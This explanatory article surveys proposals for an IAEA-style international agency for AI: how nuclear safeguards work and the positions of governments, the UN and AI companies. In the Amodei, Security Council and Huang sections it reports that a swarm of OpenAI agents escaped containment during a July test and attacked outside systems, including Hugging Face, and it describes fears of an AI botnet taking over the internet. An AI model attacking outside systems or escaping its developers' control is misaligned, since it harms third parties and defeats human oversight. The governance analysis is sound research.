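# Government, company and UN positions on an IAEA-style agency for AI

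## What an IAEA-style agency for AI would do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Since 2023, company leaders, UN officials and governments have argued over whether artificial intelligence needs a similar international body, which could inspect the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for compliance with agreed rules. OpenAI's leaders proposed such a body in 2023, and the phrase "an IAEA for AI" has been common ever since.

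People who call for an "IAEA for AI" can want very different bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that writers borrowed different things from the agency, including safety standards, technical research, inspections and help with peaceful use. Most of them also doubted that anyone could copy the agency in full.

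### The agency and the treaty behind it

Seventy states signed the IAEA Statute (1956), the agency's founding treaty, on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). It came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II gives the agency two tasks. It must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", which in practice means providing equipment, materials and training, especially to poorer countries. It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The checking that follows from this second task is called safeguards.

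Safeguards begin when a country tells the agency what nuclear material it holds, where, and for what purpose, which the agency then verifies independently, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. The IAEA likens the core of this work to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a facility's books with the state's reports, then check that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with the design the state submitted, and may take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material. It repeats this process every year and, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, ends each cycle by concluding whether each state has kept its obligations.

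How strong that conclusion is depends on how much the state lets inspectors see. At the end of June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and 144 of these also had an "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement that gives the agency access to more places and information. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61, even with a protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. An AI inspectorate worried about secret projects would need the first kind of finding, which is much stronger because it also covers undeclared material.

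The Statute alone obliges hardly any states to accept safeguards. Under it, the agency inspects its own aid projects and whatever else states ask it to inspect. For most countries, the obligation comes from a separate agreement, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to pass their weapons on. All other members promise never to acquire any, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

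Two further clauses matter for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. The first bars members from supplying nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material, so a country that refuses inspection also loses trade. The second lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

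The five recognised nuclear-weapon states face lighter rules. They admit inspectors under voluntary offers, and Nuclear Engineering International notes that the IAEA does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. Developing states have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a whole is unequal, and they have made the same complaint about AI.

The nuclear system has an inspector, the IAEA, and a rule for it to check, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came eleven years later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a similar separation for AI. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share benefits, while a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would allow only states that comply with the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced AI chips. Many shorter proposals call for an inspector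 without specifying the rule it would check.

### When a state breaks the rules

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. If the Board agrees that there is a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The agency itself can only cut off aid, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend a persistent offender's membership privileges. Sanctions are left to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weak points of AI governance, counts this dependence on the Council among the main flaws of the IAEA as a model.

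The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022), counted six states that the IAEA had reported to the UN Security Council by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The IAEA has now reported Iran twice, with different results. After the IAEA's Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

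The second case began on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed. According to The Express Tribune, reporting the breach to the Security Council took a separate resolution. The Board passed it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Sanctions are unlikely because both countries hold vetoes, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

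Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Iran had given IAEA inspectors no access to the bombed facilities since the strikes. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency has been unable to verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% purity, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again.

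One can read this as proof that the IAEA model fails, or that it works up to a point. Before the war, the agency knew the amount of Iran's most dangerous material to the tenth of a kilogram, a remarkable level of detail about a hostile state's nuclear programme. But it had no means of its own to regain access. An agency can have considerable power to find out what a state is doing and almost none to compel it.

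### Five functions, in rising order of power

Maas and Villalobos found seven institutional models for an international AI body in the literature in 2023, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the IAEA recurs among them as the standard example of a body that enforces rules. For comparing political positions, it is cruder but more useful to sort the proposals by what the body could make a government or a company do. Five functions then cover nearly everything proposed.

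| Function | What the body could do | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Publish expert reports, with no power over states or companies | The climate panel, IPCC |
| Hosting talks | Bring governments together regularly and keep a record of what they agree | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Setting common standards and tests | Define risk thresholds, safety tests and reporting rules for states to adopt | The IAEA's nuclear safety standards |
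| Inspecting | Examine systems, sites or records and report whether they match the rules | IAEA safeguards |
| Restricting or penalising | Forbid or halt a project, withhold supplies, impose sanctions | Security Council sanctions |

The mildest function, expert assessment, has had serious advocates from the start. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would convene experts to assess what advanced systems can do and how governments should manage them, much as the IPCC does for climate. Other proposals combine precedents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the IAEA for inspection, the IPCC for assessment, and the World Trade Organization for administering rules and settling disputes. The IAEA itself performs the first four functions and a small part of the fifth.

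Belfield proposes an agency that would monitor companies and their computing facilities. He contrasts it with an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Certification is a lighter form of inspection because it checks whether a country's regulator does its job, and the certifying body would not need to enter data centres. This makes it easier for governments to accept, but a lax regulator could also fool it more easily.

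Promotion, the older half of the IAEA's work, is not on the scale. A body that shares chips, training or access to models offers benefits but has no power over anyone. Those benefits can still be the reason states accept inspection, as they were in the nuclear bargain, and some governments that speak well of an AI agency are thinking mainly of promotion.

An agency's role can also expand over time. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. He expects an AI agency to grow in the same way, starting with joint testing by national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), then moving to remote monitoring and later to trial inspections of data centres. A government might support joint testing without intending to agree to inspections.

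### One training run, fifty customers

To illustrate the differences, suppose a company plans to train a model with ten times the compute (computing power) of any before it. The data centre is in one country, the host, and the company will sell access to the model in fifty others. Some of those fifty governments fear the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

A body that assesses the science could gather experts and publish their best judgement of what a model of this size can probably do. The experts would rely on what the company had published or chose to share. The largest training runs take months, so a panel that reports once a year might well publish its view after the model had gone on sale.

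A body that hosts talks could bring together a minister from the country where an AI company is based and ministers from fifty other countries. The other ministers could ask for the company's test results and propose a common warning system, but the body could not force the company's home country to agree.

Common standards would give the fifty countries some leverage, because they are customers. The body could define a test for help with biological weapons and a score above which no model should be sold without further safeguards. Each country could then write that test into its own law and close its market to models that failed. The countries would still have to trust the company or the host country's regulator to report the result accurately. Market bans also wouldn't address models that a company uses only in-house or that a thief copies.

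Inspection would mean that the fifty no longer had to rely on anyone's word. The host would declare the run's site, number of chips and planned compute in advance. Inspectors would compare the declaration with the installed machines and their usage records, run the agreed tests themselves, and report their findings to all the member states. Whether they could tell what a data centre is computing is a hard technical question. They could not stop the run, and they could not enter the site if the host had never signed the agreement.

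A body with the power to restrict AI development could refuse permission before training began, order a pause during training, or have its members withhold chips from the host country. Only a body with this power could stop or delay the model against the host's wishes. But the host would need to have accepted that authority in advance, or the UN Security Council would have to impose it, which a host with a veto could block.

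### Who could create it, and whose word counts

Only states can create a body with the right to inspect. The IAEA's Statute needed ratification by eighteen states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, can draft plans, appoint advisers and argue in public, but it cannot give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

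The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, can set up its own bodies, and in 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI. Its resolutions on what states should do are only recommendations, but they can lead to a treaty. The preamble of the NPT refers to Assembly resolutions "calling for" such an agreement, which states then had to negotiate, sign and ratify. The Assembly can therefore assess AI, host talks and endorse standards by itself, but inspection needs the consent of the state concerned unless the Security Council orders it. The Council's decisions bind all UN members under the Charter. It imposed weapons inspections on Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War, but a permanent member would veto inspections of itself.

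The same differences determine how strong a statement is as evidence of a position. A Security Council decision is the strongest evidence short of a ratified treaty, because it creates obligations and any permanent member could have vetoed it. A recorded vote in the General Assembly shows what a government will publicly support when the text is not binding. A resolution adopted without a vote shows only that no government opposed it strongly enough to object.

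A speech by a president or prime minister states policy, but a speech is easy to make, and a successor can drop the policy. A minister's or diplomat's remark carries even less weight, unless it comes from a text the government has approved. The UN Secretary-General speaks for the office, not for the 193 member states. A company's chief executive can commit the company to cooperate with inspectors, but companies do not ratify treaties.

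A statement's conditions deserve as much attention as its rank. On 24 September 2026 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification". The Arms Control Association reported the remark with its condition, that verification be part of a diplomatic agreement. Quoted without that condition, the remark reads as an endorsement of inspections. Seven weeks later the Associated Press reported that Iran had told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed. Statements about AI should be read with the same care. A government that praises "an IAEA for AI" in a speech, and then votes only for a scientific panel, has backed assessment but has not yet committed itself on inspection.

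## AI company leaders who asked for an international authority

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May, is the best-known proposal for an IAEA for AI. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than even a human-level system. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Altman had made the comparison six days earlier, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a call for global rules might sound naive but that the IAEA was a precedent.

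### The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023

OpenAI's leaders were unusually specific about what the authority they proposed could do. They said it could set standards, carry out inspections and impose restrictions, which are three of the five functions an international body might have.

| Power OpenAI proposed | Function | What the IAEA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspecting | Inspects nuclear material and sites under safeguards agreements |
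| Require audits | Inspecting | Audits states' nuclear accounts |
| Test for compliance with safety standards | Setting standards and inspecting | Publishes safety standards, which bind only its own operations and those it assists |
| Restrict how widely a system is deployed | Restricting | Cannot close or limit a country's reactors |
| Impose levels of security | Restricting | Recommends how to guard nuclear material and leaves the guarding to states |

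The authority OpenAI proposed could order a company to keep a finished model off the market or offer it to fewer customers. That would make it stronger than the IAEA, which can report a breach but cannot order a plant to close. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested an agreement, backed by the new organisation, to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. The nuclear system has no such limit on civilian technology.

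The authority would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. OpenAI gave no number for either. A regulator can estimate compute before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run, but has to test a model to learn its capability. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a compute threshold would have to fall over time to cover equally capable models. OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the scheme workable.

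Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could build AI systems without licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of 2023's systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, and did not want to divert attention from far more powerful ones. It also wanted the authority to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Countries with opposing rules on chatbot speech could therefore belong to the same agency.

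Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then implement it. Altman and his co-founders did not explain which states would have to join, what would happen if one refused, or who would punish a company that ignored a restriction. They rejected an outright halt, partly because it would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. The same objection applies in part to their own proposal, because an authority that must find every project above a threshold would also have to watch much of the world's computing. This is easier while only a few companies can afford such projects.

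Two weeks later, in Abu Dhabi, Altman described the IAEA as an example of the world putting guard rails around a very dangerous technology, the Associated Press reported on 6 June 2023. He said he hoped the United Arab Emirates could play a real role in bringing countries together over AI, which was not that dangerous yet but could become so fast. He endorsed the comparison with the IAEA but added nothing about an AI agency's powers or membership.

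### How Altman's request changed

In May 2024, on the All-In podcast, Altman said he wanted an international agency to look at the most powerful systems and ensure reasonable safety testing. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he expected laws to be out of date within a year. He also worried about regulators doing too much. This was still a request for outside checks, but a milder one, since an agency can test a model without power over its release.

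Sam Altman's support for government approval weakened more clearly in the United States. In May 2023 he urged the Senate to create a US agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Both statements concern American law, and one can oppose a national licence and still favour international inspectors. Holding both positions is awkward, though, because OpenAI had expected countries to adopt the agency's requirements first, and a body that can restrict deployment is close to a licensing body.

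OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) asked the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and to share their safety research. Such an agreement would give governments no right to check the laboratories' work. OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as systems approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.

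At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again used the nuclear comparison, saying the world might need something like the IAEA for the international coordination of AI, able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. In 2023 he had wanted an authority that could inspect and restrict. "Coordination" is a much looser word, since a government could agree to it without admitting inspectors.

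The plan that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 8 June is similarly loose. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. This organisation should let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society can keep up.

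Slowing development would probably be the organisation's most powerful function if it could order a slowdown, but Altman and Pachocki did not say whether it could or would only help governments agree on one. If governments kept the decision, the organisation would mainly host talks. Altman and Pachocki also did not mention inspectors. Without them, a slowdown probably wouldn't last, because each party would worry that the others were continuing in secret.

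By September OpenAI was concentrating on standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, set out four aims: mandatory safety rules from Congress, more state laws in the meantime, standards agreed among laboratories, and global standards. For the global standards, he wanted "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. Each government would still have its own rules and regulator under this approach.

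Lehane also argued that the United States must set credible standards at home to lead abroad. On 21 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026), OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international effort to develop technical standards for frontier AI, including recursive self-improvement. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI backs a similar approach through Appia, an initiative to make safety practices work across companies and jurisdictions.

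OpenAI's 2026 statements could be a retreat from its 2023 plan or early steps towards it. The company still supports an eventual international organisation but has stopped listing the powers that would make it resemble the IAEA. Standards that governments adopt separately need no international agency, and a US-led effort is far from an authority above all states. But the 2023 plan also began with companies and individual countries, so OpenAI may still be following it.

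### Hassabis and a combination of bodies

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has favored a combination of institutions. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that the world should start with something like the IPCC, the climate panel. He wanted that to be followed by an equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly, to do international research on AI safety. He said an equivalent of the IAEA might one day audit AI systems.

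By early 2025 he was describing a more ambitious set of institutions. The one modeled on CERN would now do research at the frontier of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work. Another, like the IAEA, would monitor unsafe projects and deal with them. He also wanted a body like the UN above both, in which many countries would decide how to use the technology.

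Moving the most advanced work into a joint laboratory would make the inspectors' job easier. If only that laboratory were allowed to do such work, any other project of that size would break the rules, and inspectors would only have to find it. While several companies compete legally, inspectors must judge whether each one is training and testing its models properly, which is much harder. But states and companies would have to hand over their most valuable projects, a much bigger concession than admitting inspectors. OpenAI's leaders had mentioned a similar option in 2023, saying that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join.

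The institute Hassabis proposed would clearly carry out inspections. "Dealing with" unsafe projects also implies some power to restrict them, though he did not say what power. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Bloomberg that he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined it. This fits his earlier proposal, because someone would have to check that they had all stopped. The statement committed him to little, since nobody was arranging such a pause.

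### Anthropic's path to a slowdown

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, first called for testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first meeting on AI. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Clark argued that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone, and that they needed reliable ways to test systems for dangerous capabilities and flaws. He was asking for common tests and governments able to run them, which falls short of an international inspectorate.

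Over the next three years, Anthropic put more weight on which countries led in AI. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, its first priority was to ensure that democracies lead, and it called for governing the supply of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce an agreement against them. This is a direct objection to an IAEA for AI, since the IAEA cannot compel a state on its own.

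In June Amodei followed with an essay on policy, mainly about the United States. The Toda Peace Institute described the international part as a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term aspiration. It objected that a biological weapon designed with the help of a frontier model would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition. A coalition can inspect its own members but has no right to inspect the countries it leaves out, which are the ones Amodei distrusts most.

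### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, during an internal test in July. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

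By pacing, he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

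In the first step, every frontier company would take in "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the arrangement was permanent. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

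Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators amounts to inspection, though not by an international body. It goes further than IAEA safeguards in one respect, because embedded evaluators could watch the work as it happens, while nuclear inspectors only visit. But the evaluators' right of access is much weaker. A state with a safeguards agreement owes the IAEA access under international law, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its promise unless a government writes it into law.

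Under the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The limits resemble the yearly cap that OpenAI floated in 2023, but without a global organisation to support them. They would bind only companies in those democracies.

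Only in the third step would the United States and other democratic governments try to work with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible" and without ignoring how hard it is to verify compliance. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips.

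Amodei would have the United States seek China's cooperation while continuing to withhold chips. This leaves out half of the nuclear bargain, the access to technology that made inspection worth accepting. Belfield's chip agreement would keep both halves, but Amodei considers that trade too dangerous because he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China might still agree to Amodei's approach if its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as he does. But it would have less to gain than a state that joined the nuclear treaty, and so less reason to accept inspection.

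Amodei's timetable also helps explain why he began with a company's promise. The disaster he described might be less than a year away. Anthropic could admit evaluators without asking anyone, but an international agency would have to wait for governments to negotiate and ratify its founding treaty. Leicht and Singer (2026) observed in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the speed of AI.

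Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf himself questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Their response is weak evidence that Altman and Musk support an international authority, since Amodei had not proposed one. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the following days, ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A release does not necessarily break a promise to slow down, but without an agreed pace, people outside the companies cannot tell whether it does.

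In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and to pace frontier progress more generally. These rules would give a national regulator many of the powers OpenAI had once wanted for an international one. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

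### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

Eleven days after Amodei's essay, he and Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject, according to the monitoring group Security Council Report, cited in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). The forum mattered because only the Council can impose inspections on an unwilling state.

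France invited four people to brief the Council, and The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gave their speaking order. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helps lead the UN's scientific panel on AI, went first, followed by Altman. Amodei then joined by video, as did Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open models. The Council therefore heard from both the company whose agents had gone out of control in July and a company those agents had broken into. No one from Google gave a briefing, though its AI chief had described an IAEA-like institute in more detail than Amodei had.

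Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc's account of this principle does not say who would judge the case. The rule could be very strict if an outside body did so and could refuse permission, but it would change little if each company judged its own case.

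His practical requests were more modest. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said the standards should suit developers of both open and closed models and should not entrench the leading companies.

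Altman's requests at the Council were mostly for setting standards, along with better communication between governments. "Verify compliance" comes closest to inspection, but countries can verify a great deal by comparing test results that companies hand over, which is how a standards system would ordinarily work. An agency with inspection powers could check for itself, including results that a company would rather not share. Altman's requests did not go that far and were much narrower than the proposal he had signed in 2023.

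He did argue that countries should act together. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quoted him as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, which would require cooperation between countries. He recalled that rival countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology. That sounds like a reference to nuclear weapons, but he did not ask for inspectors like those used in arms control.

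Amodei gave a strong warning about the danger but was less specific about the remedy. He said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, and described the risks as "ultimately bigger than any one company". ABC News reported that he and Altman both stressed the need for global cooperation to set safety standards. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) summed up their proposals as human control, international testing standards and the prevention of misuse. Amodei's request therefore also belongs under setting standards, and his embedded evaluators remained a matter for companies and national governments.

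Some coverage made the requests sound stronger. Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, described a demand for global government intervention in place of self-regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* described the developers as urging the Council itself to establish international standards. A binding Council decision establishing such standards would be far more powerful than a set of shared tests. Altman's request, as quoted by Reuters, was milder. He asked for democratic processes, accountable governments and cooperation between them.

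OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so international inspectors could not enter their US data centres without the US government's consent. The day before the session, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

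## Companies that objected, and doubts about the companies' motives

Trump had support within the industry. In 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, became the best-known business leader to reject the warnings that Altman and Amodei took to the Security Council.

### Nvidia's case against the warnings

In July Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). In September he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and said that people who spread such fears must have "ulterior reasons". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) also reported that he advised a G20 meeting that month that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not "hypothetical, theoretical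 harm". He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

An international inspectorate's main purpose would be to catch dangers before they caused a disaster, so it would have little to do under Huang's rule of waiting for actual harm. Regulators could learn from car crashes because each one was small, but waiting would be reckless if an AI failure could be as large as Amodei fears. Huang's rule is just ordinary product regulation if AI failures couldn't be that large.

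Huang does accept that AI agents can escape their developers' control. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he attributed the July attack on Hugging Face to poor containment and a failure to tell the agents which methods were off limits. If laboratories have no way of containing such tests, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'* that he also supported third-party safety auditors, and that he warned that companies selling unsafe products faced civil and possibly criminal liability. Huang rejects the risk of extinction but accepts some remedies, including private inspection. Shutting down a laboratory would be harsher than anything Altman requested at the Council, though Huang did not explain who would order it.

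Huang's most relevant argument against copying the nuclear system came in April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared compute to enriched uranium. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". He argued that China already had enough chips to train dangerous models, that it had enough energy to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that better algorithms had contributed more to AI progress than hardware. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk and to agree on "what not to use the AI for".

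Huang was arguing against export controls, but his reasons would also count against an agency that relied on tracking or withholding chips. Under Belfield's chip agreement, for example, a country that could manage without the chips would have little reason to admit inspectors. Patel replied that China had perhaps a tenth of America's computing power, which would give American companies time to find and fix software flaws before China could exploit them. Huang said that the United States had a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else. This is consistent with his argument against export controls only if a dangerous model needs fairly little computing power.

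Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells the chips that an agency might track or ration. Axios noted that the company had won approval to resume some exports to China. But stricter safety rules would not necessarily hurt Nvidia. Huang told Klein that the compute used for evaluating models could grow tenfold. On 28 September, Nvidia launched a safety platform that it said could have stopped the Hugging Face attack.

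### Meta, Yann LeCun and open models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued at greater length against controls on AI research. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs the company AMI Labs. At Meta he championed open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run. In 2023 he said regulating AI research would lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He called the idea that only a few companies could be trusted with AI "incredibly arrogant", The Decoder reported.

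In February 2024 LeCun called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous", saying that AI makes people smarter while nuclear weapons exist to destroy cities. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, added that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI has many applications. Both accepted regulation of products but not of research (Wodecki, 2024, *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*). Rossi's point is weaker against a comparison with the IAEA than against one with bombs. The agency spends much of its time inspecting civilian reactors and fuel because nuclear technology has both peaceful and military uses.

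LeCun made his argument at the UN Security Council in December 2024, according to the record of its *9821st meeting* (2024). He said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", and expected even superintelligent systems to remain under human control. He wanted rigorous testing of the underlying models, but instead of an inspectorate, he proposed that countries jointly train a free, open model in data centres around the world and align their rules so that nothing hindered open models.

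LeCun's reassurance rested partly on the weakness of AI in 2024, which he said could not really reason or plan. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this no longer holds. LeCun now blames such incidents on leaky test environments (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*) and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He and Huang may be right about the cause, but this is hardly an argument against inspection, because an inspector could check whether a laboratory's test environment leaks.

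LeCun rejects both the risk and any control of research, but he did not always speak for Meta. He said he had tried to persuade its leaders to back the shared model, but the idea "didn't quite fly" (quoted in Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He now pursues it through a non-profit venture, Project Tapestry. Meta has objected mainly to regulation. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code created legal uncertainty. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was among speakers who warned the G20 that aggressive rules could limit AI's benefits, according to OODA Loop.

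Open models would be hard for an agency modelled on the IAEA to control because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied at almost no cost. Once a developer publishes them, inspectors cannot recall them or monitor their use, so the agency could control an open model only by acting before its release. Defenders of open models fear this power most, because a rule requiring developers to keep control of their models would in effect forbid publishing them.

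Delangue, who supports open models and whose company distributes them, and the other three speakers invited to the Security Council all said that AI's rapid development brought risks and regulatory challenges, Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

### Microsoft and the Chinese developers

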